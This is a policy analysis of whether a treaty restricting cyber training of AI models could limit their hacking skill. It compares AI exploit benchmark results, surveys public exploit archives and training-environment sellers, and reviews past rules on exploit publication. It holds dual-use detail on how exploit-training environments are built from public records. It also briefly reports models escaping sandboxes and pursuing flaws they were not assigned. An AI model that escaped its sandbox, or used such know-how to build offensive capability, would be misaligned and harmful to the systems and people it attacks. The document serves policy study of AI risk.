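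Even in discovery, the apparent tie between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 may partly reflect a limit of the test. Mythos 5.1, released in September, crashed 78.7% of the targets, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, although it beat Mythos 5 at exploitation in every test that Anthropic reported. All three models scored between 78% and 80% despite their different strengths, so the remaining targets may be out of reach under the test's conditions. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported further gains with its November model, so discovery can still improve by some measure. A harder discovery test might therefore have shown Mythos 5 ahead of Opus 5.

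The difference in exploitation is more certain, though how certain depends on the test. One model completed exploits on 4 targets and the other on 13. These counts are small, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. The Firefox gap is far too large to be explained by chance alone, but the 250 trials are not separate problems. A model has some freedom to choose which crash to develop, so a few easily exploited flaws could account for many of the successes.

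### Attacks on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute got a different result when it tested an early snapshot of Opus 5 on three of its cyber ranges. It found Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 and the older Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, in 8 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 completed it in 6 of 10. This makes it unlikely that Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5, but it doesn't show that Opus 5 is better, because two equally good models would differ by two or more successes in close to half of such comparisons.

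No model had completed "Doing Life", a similar network with basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any model before it, but completed fewer steps on average than either Mythos model. On "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 never succeeded, though Opus 5 got further on average. The institute judges that Opus 5 can attack a small company's network if security is weak and the model already has a way in.

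The result probably differs because these networks require different skills. The institute builds them around outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker has to notice these openings, try them in a sensible order and keep track of dozens of steps, but rarely needs to invent a way past the memory protections of a modern browser. Persistence and planning also help a model write software, so general training would plausibly supply them.

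Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fit this explanation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos, to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks on a company network, and that the institute rated its overall attack skill close to that of Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 made little headway against V8, averaging 4.44 flags on ExploitBench in Anthropic's measurements, compared with 9.90 for Mythos Preview.

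CyScenarioBench fits less well. It also tests long operations, yet Mythos 5 solved 47.0% and Opus 5 only 33.7%. This may be because Irregular's scenarios include monitoring that responds to the attacker and simulated employees of varying alertness, while the institute's ranges have no active defenders and nothing happens when a tool detects the intrusion. With only nine scenarios, though, a few that happen to suit one model could explain the difference.

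For a treaty, the results on networks matter at least as much as those on browsers, because many real intrusions depend on unpatched software and stolen passwords. If a model without cyber training is almost as good at exploiting these weaknesses, models would keep much of the skill that ordinary criminals could use even if the training were banned. The ban would mainly reduce their ability to develop exploits for well-defended software, which matter more to intelligence services and the most capable criminal groups.

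### What the comparison can prove

A proper experiment would change only the cyber training, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in general ability. Anthropic considers Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, which has the same parameters as Mythos 5, although Opus 5 matches or beats Fable 5 on many tests of ordinary work. It is also uncertain whether Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in cyber training.

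Anthropic says it trained Mythos 5 on public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, then trained it further to be a good assistant. The company doesn't say in that account whether the training included security tasks. Its account for Mythos 5.1 is almost identical, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the one for the November model. Anthropic made an explicit statement about Opus 5, so its silence about Mythos 5 could be taken as a hint that Mythos 5 did get such training.

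Anthropic, by contrast, said when it introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026 that it had not explicitly trained the model's hacking skills and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The AI researcher Beren Millidge suspects that Anthropic did train them. The AI Security Institute leans towards Anthropic's view that such skills are emergent. But test results can't show what a developer trained on, and a company has some reason to call the skills emergent, since deliberately teaching a model to break into computers is harder to defend in public.

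Suppose first that Mythos 5 did have cyber training. That training then added at most about as much as the gap between the two models, because some of the gap must come from Mythos 5's greater general ability. This means up to 36 percentage points on Firefox, up to 13 on CyScenarioBench and almost nothing on finding crashes. The training could have added more if Opus 5 was the better programmer in some relevant way, because that would have narrowed the gap.

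If Mythos 5 had no cyber training, the gap between it and Opus 5 is not evidence of what such training adds. Mythos 5's own result would then be the stronger evidence, because it would mean that a general model can write a working exploit for a browser engine in almost nine trials out of ten without having practised on security tasks. That would be worse for a treaty than if Mythos 5 did have cyber training. But even if it did, a ban on such training would still have left the world with Opus 5, which wrote 99 full exploits for V8.

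The gap between the models may depend on the time allowed per task as well as on training. Mowshowitz observes in *Claude Opus 5* that on ExploitGym, another test of exploit development, Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 when each has two hours per task but falls behind when each has six. This could be because Mythos 5 learned more about exploits, or just because it is better at long projects of any kind.

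The word "deliberately" also limits what we can conclude from Opus 5. Anthropic trained it on public web pages, with data up to May 2026, and says it cleaned the data with filters and classifiers but doesn't mention removing security material. As with any large web crawl, the data almost certainly included some exploit material, perhaps even discussions of the flaws in these tests. Ordinary programming tasks also teach relevant skills. For example, training a model to fix crashes in C programs teaches it how memory errors work. If some of the synthetic data came from a model that was good at hacking, Opus 5 could have learned a little of that skill from it.

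Opus 5 is therefore evidence about leaving practice targets and security tasks out of training, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if a developer removed exploit datasets from all of a model's training data.

### Who benefits most from cyber training

The small models in the previous section improved greatly with cyber training, while Opus 5 did well without it. Both results make sense if targeted training mostly makes up for missing general ability. Results on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, give some support for this. Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1% of the flaws without cyber-focused training, and Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8%. Xiaomi's MiMo is much weaker than Mythos 5 at developing exploits, but it had practised exactly this kind of task and reproduced 94.0%. Anthropic and Xiaomi ran the test separately and may have given their models different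 tools or amounts of time, so MiMo's lead could be smaller than it looks.

A limit on training environments would then hurt developers behind the frontier most, because they could no longer use cyber training to catch up on particular skills. Leading developers would lose less, since their general models would keep improving. States without a leading laboratory would therefore have reason to object to a treaty, while states worried about many new actors acquiring hacking skill might see this effect as its main attraction.

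A limit might also hurt attackers more than defenders. If cyber training mainly adds the final steps of exploit development rather than the ability to find flaws, defenders would lose less from a ban, because they can often fix a flaw once they know where it is. Anthropic already makes a similar distinction in Opus 5, whose safeguards let any customer look for flaws in source code but block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. However, this argument depends on Mythos 5 having had cyber training, which is disputed.

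### How long the difference lasts

Anthropic published its system card for Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, and the one for Opus 5 on July 24. Neither model had cyber-focused training, so comparing them shows how much general progress can improve hacking skill in eight weeks. Full exploits rose from 22 to 131 out of 250 on Firefox and from 2 to 99 out of 410 on ExploitBench. Opus 5 closed 97% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in finding crashes, 75% in full ExploitBench exploits, 55% in full Firefox exploits, 41% on CyScenarioBench and 31% in complete OSS-Fuzz exploits.

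The two releases were eight weeks apart, but Anthropic may have worked on Opus 5 for much longer, and one jump isn't enough to estimate a reliable rate of improvement. The jump does show that general training can improve exploit development, the skill in which Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 the most.

Another way to measure the delay is by when Opus 5 caught up with earlier Mythos models. Anthropic published its card for Mythos Preview on April 7, three and a half months before the one for Opus 5. By July, Opus 5 had passed Mythos Preview at finding crashes (79.4% against 76.7%) and matched it on ExploitBench's average number of flags. It was still behind on full Firefox exploits (52.4% against 70.8%) and complete OSS-Fuzz exploits (4 against 12). A model without cyber training therefore trailed Anthropic's best by less than four months on some measures and by more on others.

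Meanwhile, the best models had also improved. Mythos 5.1 wrote full Firefox exploits in 98.0% of trials, completed 17 exploits on OSS-Fuzz and succeeded in 222 of the 410 ExploitBench runs. A state that gave up cyber training while a rival kept it could therefore stay behind in exploit development for as long as the rival kept improving, even if its own models got better every few months.

Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Mythos 5.1 and meets or exceeds it on every cyber evaluation reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. This could be the most important result, depending on whether Anthropic again left out cyber training. If it did, general progress erased even the difference in exploit development within weeks. If it didn't, the training could explain the result. Anthropic's summary of the cyber evaluations for Opus 5.5 doesn't repeat the statement the company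 made about Opus 5, so the summary supports neither conclusion.

General ability may have been enough, but similar general scores don't guarantee similar exploit development. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the new model at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, and Fable 5.1 is Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, so Opus 5.5 might be expected to match Mythos 5.1 at hacking too. But Opus 5 also came close to Mythos 5 on many general tests and still fell well short on Firefox.

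It is no clearer whether OpenAI uses cyber-specific training. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes an automated system that used "our cyber model" to find, confirm and write patches for 948 Linux flaws, each of which would let an ordinary user of a machine gain greater control over it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. The name suggests a specialist model but doesn't establish cyber-specific training, because a developer can give a separate name to a model that differs only in having looser safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

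### Taking the knowledge out

Developers can go beyond leaving out practice tasks and deliberately weaken a model's hacking skill. While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" its cyber abilities, or lower them while keeping its other abilities. Testing whether this works would require comparing the same model with and without the intervention, on both hacking and ordinary programming. If both got worse by the same amount, the intervention would have weakened the model in general, not its hacking skill in particular.

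Another option is to filter the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on tests of that subject and about as well as the others on unrelated tests. Fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text did not fully restore the missing knowledge.

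The models in this study differed only in what the researchers had changed, so it provides a controlled comparison that the Claude models don't. But the study covered biology, and there are several reasons to expect a weaker effect for hacking.

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as which change makes a virus spread more easily. If the model hasn't read them, testing its guesses takes a laboratory. Exploits, however, follow from how memory, compilers and operating systems work, which a model has to know to be a good programmer. It can also test a guess in seconds by running the program. Opus 5 crashed four-fifths of its OSS-Fuzz targets without any clue about where the flaws were.

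Security material is also harder to recognise than dangerous biology. A biology filter can look for the names of pathogens and laboratory methods, but the patch for Lanternfish might be two lines that check the size of an image, with the comment "fix crash on malformed file". Nothing marks the patch as security material, although a model can learn about the flaw from it. A filter strict enough to catch such patches would also remove a large share of the examples from which models learn to repair code. A looser filter could remove exploit collections and hacking write-ups while losing fewer of those examples, but it would leave most of the underlying knowledge in place.

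O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. This weakness is more serious for hacking than for biology, because a hacking agent normally has such information available. In ExploitBench the model receives the patch that fixes the flaw, and in real use an agent with internet access can look up the advisory and any published exploit. Filtering would make the model depend on these documents, which would hinder it only if they were hard to find.

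Finally, someone could train the skill back in. While 300 million tokens failed to restore the biological knowledge, Xiaomi used 11 billion tokens of cybersecurity data for its small model, over 30 times as much. The two figures come from different fields and training methods, so they don't show that a filtered model would regain the skill. But a developer trying to undo an open-weight model's filtering would have plenty of data, and could add practice targets.

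## How much of the material is already public, and can it be withdrawn?

The exploit material already public is enough to train a small hacking model many times over, and too many people hold copies for any agreement to withdraw it. Frontier developers may need a steady supply of fresh, difficult targets with reliable graders, which are scarcer. Companies sell such targets but build them largely from the same public records.

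### What anyone can download

*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) counted the main public collections in February 2026 as part of a study of which exploits attract attention on GitHub, the code-hosting site. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched more widely, gathering reports from 13 exploit databases, bug trackers and code sites. Some material also comes packaged with targets and graders, as in *CyberGym* and ExploitGym. The count for ExploitGym's current release comes from *ExploitGym Complete Answers*, an unofficial set of solutions by shirman.

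| Collection | What it holds | Size | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE catalogue | Records of disclosed vulnerabilities | 332,207 | Akhoundali and colleagues |
| Exploit-DB | Exploits from public submissions and mailing lists | 46,991 | Akhoundali and colleagues |
| GitHub | Repositories with exploits for catalogued flaws | 19,572, covering 8,453 flaws | Akhoundali and colleagues |
| Nuclei | Templates that scan web services for weaknesses | 12,644 | Akhoundali and colleagues |
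| Metasploit | Exploits that all run from one program | 2,628 | Akhoundali and colleagues |
| 13 databases, trackers and code sites | Reports of how to trigger a flaw | 470,921 | Dang and colleagues |
| CyberGym | Packaged tasks in reproducing real flaws | 1,507, from 188 projects | *CyberGym* |
| ExploitGym | Packaged tasks in exploiting real flaws | 869 | shirman |

Adding these numbers together would count many flaws several times. The 13 sources in the wider search include Exploit-DB, Metasploit and GitHub. More than half of the 470,921 reports come from two bug trackers, Red Hat's and the one for the programming language PHP. The entries from these trackers are probably mostly bug reports, with few finished exploits. Only 87,251 of the reports included a CVE identifier, and they covered 49,667 different flaws, or 21.1% of the catalogue at the time.

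Websites that combine several archives can inflate the count even more. One of them has advertised 145,600 "exploits" in its *Exploit Database* (which is separate from Exploit-DB), but the entries at the top of the list were all write-ups. The same site's *Latest Vulnerabilities with Public Exploits* lists 53,712 flaws. Dang and colleagues found a similar number, so around 50,000 is a fair estimate of how many flaws have some kind of demonstration that anyone can download.

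Much of this material is hard to use as published. Dang and colleagues had eight people try to reproduce 150 flaws from public reports, and they succeeded directly with only 42. The reports often left out the software version or setup instructions. After the team combined reports from different sources and used a language model to fill gaps and diagnose errors, the success rate rose from 28% to 78.7%. Turning a public report into a practice target therefore takes work, but a language model can now do part of it.

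Metasploit is much smaller, and its exploits share a common format, so a user can run one without understanding it. Rapid7, the security company that maintains Metasploit, put the total at about 4,500 modules, including supporting tools, in *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released* (2026). Version 6.5 lets an AI agent search the modules and, if the user turns on the riskier functions, run them. An agent with that access can use exploits that were not in its training data.

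Hacking challenges are just as easy to get. The instructions for *CTF-Dojo* are essentially two commands, one to download a university's archive of past competitions and one to convert it into practice environments. Developers can also use text. *Cyber-Zero* drew on more than 6,000 public write-ups.

### How researchers built ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) shows that a team can build hundreds of exploit-development tasks from public records. Each task gives a model a vulnerable program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and the model has to turn these into an attack that runs unauthorized code. The paper describes 898 tasks. The current release has 869, of which 502 involve userspace programs (ordinary software that runs outside the core of the operating system), 181 Chrome's V8 engine and 186 the Linux kernel.

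Most of the userspace tasks started as crashes that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found and CyberGym had already packaged. Wang and colleagues added flaws from OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. People had found some of these by reading code, so they had no input to trigger them. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the missing inputs and checked each one by hand. They also rebuilt every program without its sanitizer, which would have stopped the program at the first memory error and made an exploit impossible.

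For V8, Wang and colleagues used Chromium's public issue tracker. Google keeps the crash files from its own V8 fuzzer private, but this was only a small obstacle, because developers who fix a flaw usually publish a unit test with the patch. This is a short program that checks that the flaw is gone, and the researchers recovered the triggering code from it. They also used reports with a demonstration attached. Of 403 candidates, they kept the 185 they could confirm on the old version of V8.

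The kernel tasks came from kernelCTF and syzbot. KernelCTF is a Google program that publishes working kernel exploits with detailed write-ups, so the researchers had to cut each exploit down, with an AI agent's help, to an input that only triggers the flaw. Syzbot is an automated service that fuzzes the kernel and publishes each crash with a short program that reproduces it.

The V8 tasks are the hardest case for a treaty. A ban on publishing exploits would not have stopped the researchers from making them, because the useful information was in ordinary software tests, which developers write to make sure later changes don't bring back a fixed flaw. A rule strict enough to cover these tests would interfere with maintaining open-source software.

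Other people can now reuse the finished tasks. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) tests a team of open-weight agents on ExploitGym, and anyone who can run such a test can usually train on it as well. Another benchmark, OpenReward's *CVE-Bench*, offers 40 critical flaws in web applications as 80 tasks with an automatic check, under a licence that allows almost any use. *ExploitBench* (2026), which has just 41 tasks, advises users against running reinforcement learning on them, according to a summary in SourcePulse's *exploitbench*, but compliance is voluntary.

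### What is not public

The largest private collections on offer belong to companies that sell training environments to AI developers. Bugcrowd's *Cybersecurity RL environments for frontier AI* advertises more than 100,000 environments. *Bugcrowd launches RL environments for AI security training* (Mitchell, 2026) reports "hundreds of thousands". Both figures are the company's own claims, and they count environments rather than separate flaws. Bugcrowd configures each environment for one kind of task, such as finding, exploiting or patching a flaw, so one flaw could account for several.

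Bugcrowd says it builds the environments only from open-source software, so its customers are paying it to get old programs running, confirm the flaws and write graders. The company quotes an unnamed manager at a frontier laboratory as saying that building even a few hundred environments would have taken the whole team years. The quote comes from an advertisement and is hard to reconcile with CTF-Dojo, which prepared its challenges automatically. But grading attacks on real programs is much harder than checking a flag, so the manager may be exaggerating less than the comparison suggests.

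A second seller, Turing, lists public CVE records and security advisories among its sources. It also plants weaknesses in real code and writes some vulnerable services from scratch. Turing says it removes the patches, advisory text and project history from tasks based on known flaws, so that a model can't find the answer by looking up the CVE number. If that works, a seller can turn public flaws into tasks that feel new to customers without finding any new vulnerabilities.

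Little information is available about buyers and prices. Bugcrowd told Mitchell that providers of large language models already use its product, but didn't name them. Its advertisement gives no price and invites customers to discuss a pilot. The $500 million a year that leading Chinese laboratories reportedly spend with American suppliers is too broad a figure to show who buys this kind of product or what it costs.

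Developers can also build their own environments, as Xiaomi did, and keep them private. Licensing the sellers would therefore favour laboratories with enough engineers to build them.

States and exploit brokers also hold private exploits for flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Outsiders can't count them. Their secrecy makes them valuable in a real attack because the target has no patch, but it adds little to their value for training. A developer can install last year's version of a program and train a model on a publicly known flaw.

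A model trained on secret exploits may still learn techniques that are rare in public material. Wang and colleagues point out that ExploitGym has no tasks for Windows, iOS or Android, and closed systems like these are harder to rebuild from public records than open-source software. An intelligence service with its own collection of phone exploits could train a model on them without buying or downloading anything. It would also have a reason to be careful, since the model might reveal them.

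### The stock and the flow

Withdrawing material can mean removing what already exists or stopping new material from appearing. Existing material is hard to remove because it has been copied. Stopping new material is a different problem, because that material comes from the everyday work of finding and fixing flaws.

Exploit-DB is an example of a public archive with many copies. OffSec, a security training company, runs it as a free public service and includes vulnerable software alongside the exploits, according to OffSec's *Exploit Database*. Users of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, can install the archive on their own machines with one command and search it offline, according to the security company Penligent. If OffSec closed the website, anyone who had installed the archive could put their copy online.

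Some public sources disappear without a treaty. Dang and colleagues found that three databases they hoped to use were no longer maintained, and that five others prohibited automated collection for commercial reasons. They still gathered 470,921 reports. Exploits also become harder to use as the software around them ages, but old versions of open-source targets remain in the project's public history. To withdraw the Lanternfish target completely, a state would have to erase the faulty version of the library from every copy of that history, which the maintainers need to trace later bugs.

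### An illustration: removing 95% of an archive

Suppose an archive holds 10,000 hacking challenges, and an international agreement removes 95% of them from every computer in the world. That leaves 500 challenges, about the same as the number of traces (486) that CTF-Dojo trained its model on.

The comparison is inexact because a challenge doesn't always yield exactly one trace. CTF-Dojo got 486 traces from 658 challenges, and at that rate 500 challenges would yield about 370. A developer could make up the difference by keeping more than two traces per challenge or by generating new puzzles, as other projects have done. The agreement would have to remove well over 95% of the archive to prevent training on even this small scale.

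The example also favors the treaty, because it assumes that every copy of a removed challenge is gone. In practice, an agreement might remove 95% of the copies, and one complete copy among the remaining 5% would be enough to restore the entire archive.

### How fast new material arrives

In early 2026, the CVE catalogue was growing by 212 entries a day, according to Akhoundali and colleagues, and the pace has risen since. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, an average of more than 300 a day and over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

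Public demonstrations can appear soon after a flaw is disclosed. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined serious flaws that attackers were known to have used and that had a published proof of concept. The proof of concept came out a median of 12 days after disclosure. These flaws attract the most attention, and most others never get a public demonstration.

The best-known archives take in very little of the new material. Exploit-DB grew by less than 3%, from 45,784 entries when Dang and colleagues collected their data to 46,991 in February 2026, while the number of catalogued vulnerabilities grew by about 41% between the two studies. Metasploit gained 139 modules in 2025, according to Rapid7's *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up* (2026). A treaty focused on these archives would miss most of the new material.

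A rough calculation gives an idea of the flow that developers could use. Suppose 212 flaws are disclosed each day, 21.1% get a public proof of concept, and people with a language model can reproduce 78.7% of those:

212 × 0.211 × 0.787 ≈ 35 targets a day, or nearly 13,000 a year

At this rate, new flaws could replace the 9,500 missing challenges from the illustration in about nine months. Both percentages come from older flaws, and the second is based on a sample of 150, so the actual time could be quite different. The estimate also leaves out crashes that never receive a CVE identifier, which are the main source of tasks for both CyberGym and ExploitGym.

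Models are also starting to produce this material. *Ulysses* (2026) describes a system in which an agent attacks a running web application and, whenever the attack succeeds, a second agent writes a script that repeats it. The test set contains 25 real flaws, 11 of which had no public exploit. Each success on one of those 11 produces an exploit that wasn't available before and a target to practise it on.

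ExploitGym had a similar effect by accident. GPT-5.5 captured the flag in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. Claude Mythos Preview did this in 69 of its 226 captures. Usually the model found a more useful flaw near the original one. Sometimes it rejected the original flaw as useless and searched the program for another. Some of these other flaws were probably already known, since the programs were old versions, but a target built around one flaw clearly contains material for more than one task.

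### Does frontier training need more than the public supplies?

The best reply to this is that the public material is good enough for training small models but inadequate for the strongest ones. A frontier model may be able to solve every challenge in an old archive, in which case training on that archive would not improve it, however many copies exist. On this view, states could leave the old material public and restrict the supply of new environments that are difficult enough to improve the strongest models.

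There is good evidence for the first half of the argument. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which models went from solving 6% of CTF challenges to over 75% in twenty months. Public solutions make the problem worse, since a model may remember the answer. Frontier developers also seem to want very many environments. Brumley's figure for some of Bugcrowd's partners is up to 10,000 a month, which would be up to 120,000 a year, or about nine times the estimate above.

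However, Bugcrowd makes its environments from open-source flaws too. To reach such numbers, it must get several tasks out of each flaw, use crashes without CVE identifiers, or find new flaws itself. The last is plausible because, as Mitchell reports, the product uses technology from Mayhem Security, which Bugcrowd bought for its automated software testing. A competitor could take the same approach. The high volume is stronger evidence that developers value a large supply than that the supply depends on anything secret.

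Public records can also provide difficult tasks. In May 2026, the best result on ExploitGym was 157 of 898 tasks solved, by Mythos Preview with a two-hour limit and the standard defences switched off. All the models together, including some runs of six hours, solved 239. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences back on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's total fell to 45. This change made the tasks much harder without requiring any new flaws.

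This evidence has two weaknesses. Not every ExploitGym task has a reference exploit, so some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit and therefore useless for training. Models are also getting better at the tasks, so a developer relying on ExploitGym would need to keep replacing it. Xiaomi's MiMo has since scored 17.8%, about the same as Mythos Preview in May, although the test conditions may have differed.

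It isn't clear that private environments are harder than public ones. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran attacking agents in private, military-grade cyber ranges, and the agents took full control of the simulated network in every scenario. On MHBench, an open-source range, the agents captured only 67 of 164 flags. The comparison is a little unfair, since they had 60 minutes on MHBench and no time limit on the private ranges.

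Adding a second AI agent to defend the network made the ranges harder. The attacker's success rate fell from 100% to zero in two of the MHBench scenarios, and in one of the military scenarios the attacker went from controlling all 16 machines to controlling none. A small model that runs on an organisation's own hardware blocked as many captures on MHBench as a frontier model did. A developer could therefore use a modest defending model to make an easy public range hard again, and the range would get harder as the defender improved.

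Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues only tested agents, though. To train one, a developer would have to weaken the defender until the attacker sometimes succeeded. It is also uncertain whether skill gained this way would carry over to real networks.

On balance, the reply is right that frontier developers need more than a downloaded archive, but most of the rest is the labour of building environments. Restricting the companies that sell this labour would raise costs and cause delays, especially for developers without enough security engineers of their own. The delays would probably shrink over time, because models can already write missing crash inputs and repair incomplete reports, and environments get cheaper to build as models get better at programming.

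## What happened when governments and platforms restricted exploit information?

Since 2001, governments and platforms have restricted publishing exploits, sending them across borders, and handling them with criminal intent. They have often had to narrow these rules so that defenders could keep working. A developer that downloads public exploits and trains a model on them in its own country, for a lawful purpose, ordinarily breaks none of these rules.

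### Wassenaar's control on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and license their export. The group decides by consensus, and its lists have no legal force until each member writes them into national law. In December 2013 it added controls related to "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold surveillance tools to governments that used them against dissidents.

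To meet the definition, software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or alter data, or change a program's normal execution path so that the program runs instructions from outside. An exploit that bypasses the operating system's memory protections and takes control of Lanternfish would qualify.

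Wassenaar members agreed to require export licences for products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, such as the console from which a police force infects and monitors phones, but not for the intrusion software itself. They also agreed to require licences for technology used to develop intrusion software. Wassenaar defines technology as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, so a private explanation of how to write an exploit could count. Information already in the public domain is exempt.

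Security researchers objected to both the definition and the technology control. Sergey Bratus and colleagues argued in 2014 that the definition described techniques that ordinary security and debugging software also uses. The dispute grew in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed to require a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for products that supported exploits for undisclosed flaws. Google's Neil Martin and Tim Willis wrote that the company would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences to continue its normal security work.

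The public-domain exemption also gave researchers an incentive to publish exploits instead of disclosing them privately, which is usually safer. A researcher could publish a working exploit without a licence, but might need one to send it privately to a maintainer in another country.

Some effects appeared before the American rule existed. In 2015 HP pulled out of Mobile Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Tokyo, because Japan's version of the control was difficult to comply with. This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody can count the exploits that researchers decided not to share. But it does show that people with lawful aims changed their behaviour because they weren't sure what the rule covered.

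The United States withdrew its proposal and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the group exempted two activities from the technology control. One is vulnerability disclosure, which it defined as identifying or reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. The other is cyber incident response, which it defined as exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The group also narrowed the control on products, replacing broad words such as "operation" with "command and control".

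The European Union applied the 2013 control from the end of 2014, but the American version took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the members agreed to the control. The American version came with a licence exception that allows most exports of these items without an application. The exception excludes many government customers, most private customers in countries such as China, and any sale where the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item to break into systems without permission.

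The control probably did little to reduce the trade in spyware, because a licensing rule stops only the sales that the exporting government wants to stop. Italy gave the company Hacking Team a general export licence and revoked it in 2016, after leaked company files exposed its dealings with repressive governments. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that later used it against journalists.

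The 2017 exemptions cover exchanges with people who are fixing a flaw or handling an incident. An AI developer buying exploits to train on is usually doing neither, so an American company that sold a Chinese laboratory private write-ups of working exploits might already need a licence.

Most of the material would still fall outside the control. The faulty old version of Lanternfish isn't intrusion software, and neither is the grader that checks for a crash. Public exploits are exempt, and a developer that trains domestically exports nothing. The control could affect cross-border sales of private exploit techniques, which are a small part of the supply.

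### China's 2021 vulnerability rules

China went further and regulated publication itself. Three agencies issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities in July 2021, and the rules took effect on September 1 of that year. They limit what anyone who publishes a vulnerability may do:

- **Timing:** nobody may publish details before the product's maker has a fix, unless two ministries have assessed an early release.
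- **Tools:** nobody may publish or supply programs made specifically to exploit flaws for activities that endanger network security.
- **Foreign recipients:** nobody may give undisclosed vulnerability information to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

The regulations also require makers of network products to report each flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The report must cover the affected versions, the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do, but it doesn't have to include an exploit. A fix often takes weeks, so the state can learn about a flaw well before users can protect themselves.

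In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source logging library, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the library. International disclosure norms recommend doing this, but the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly informed the ministry as well. Other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that reporting to the maintainer was not enough.

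The effect of China's 2021 rules on disclosure in general is harder to measure, because either of two earlier events could by itself have reduced the number of Chinese reports to foreign makers. China discouraged its researchers from entering foreign hacking contests in 2018, and the United States put Qihoo 360, whose researchers had found many flaws in American products, on a trade blacklist in 2020.

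The evidence about state access is better. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how reports move from the ministry's database to other bodies, including an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Microsoft argued in its *Digital Defense Report 2022* that Chinese groups' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the first full year of the reporting requirement. Microsoft inferred this from the timing, and the groups may have improved for other reasons, or Microsoft may have become better at catching them. But the study makes Microsoft's explanation plausible by showing a route from the database to the intelligence service.

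Rules that delay the publication of exploits help defenders far more than they help anyone trying to limit training. If an exploit for Lanternfish appears two months late, many users will have installed the fix by then, so the exploit is less useful to attackers. But a model can learn just as much from it, because the model's developer can still install the old version.

Second, a state that restricts publication but requires reports to itself gets material that other developers can't. Reports from makers of phones, routers and industrial equipment would be especially useful because public practice targets for closed products are rare. There is no public evidence that China trains models on these reports. But if a treaty copied this arrangement, each government would collect the material that its companies had to keep private, and the most capable state attackers would be the last to run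 short of it.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

GitHub adopted its rule in response to a dispute over a single file. On March 2, 2021, Microsoft released fixes for several flaws that attackers were already exploiting in Exchange, its email server. On March 10, the Vietnamese researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed it within hours, saying that the code targeted a recently disclosed flaw under active attack.

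GitHub had a sensible reason to remove the exploit code, since tens of thousands of servers were still without the fix. Many researchers objected that the removal looked like special treatment, because Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had made the faulty product, and GitHub routinely hosted exploits for other companies' software. They also said defenders use such code to test whether their servers are vulnerable. The most capable attackers didn't need it, and by March 10 the security company ESET had already counted at least ten hacking groups using the flaws.

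The removal gained very little time. The security firm Praetorian had worked out most of the attack by comparing the software before and after Microsoft's patch, and another researcher published a more usable exploit within days. The delay may still have protected some servers from less skilled attackers, but nobody has measured how many.

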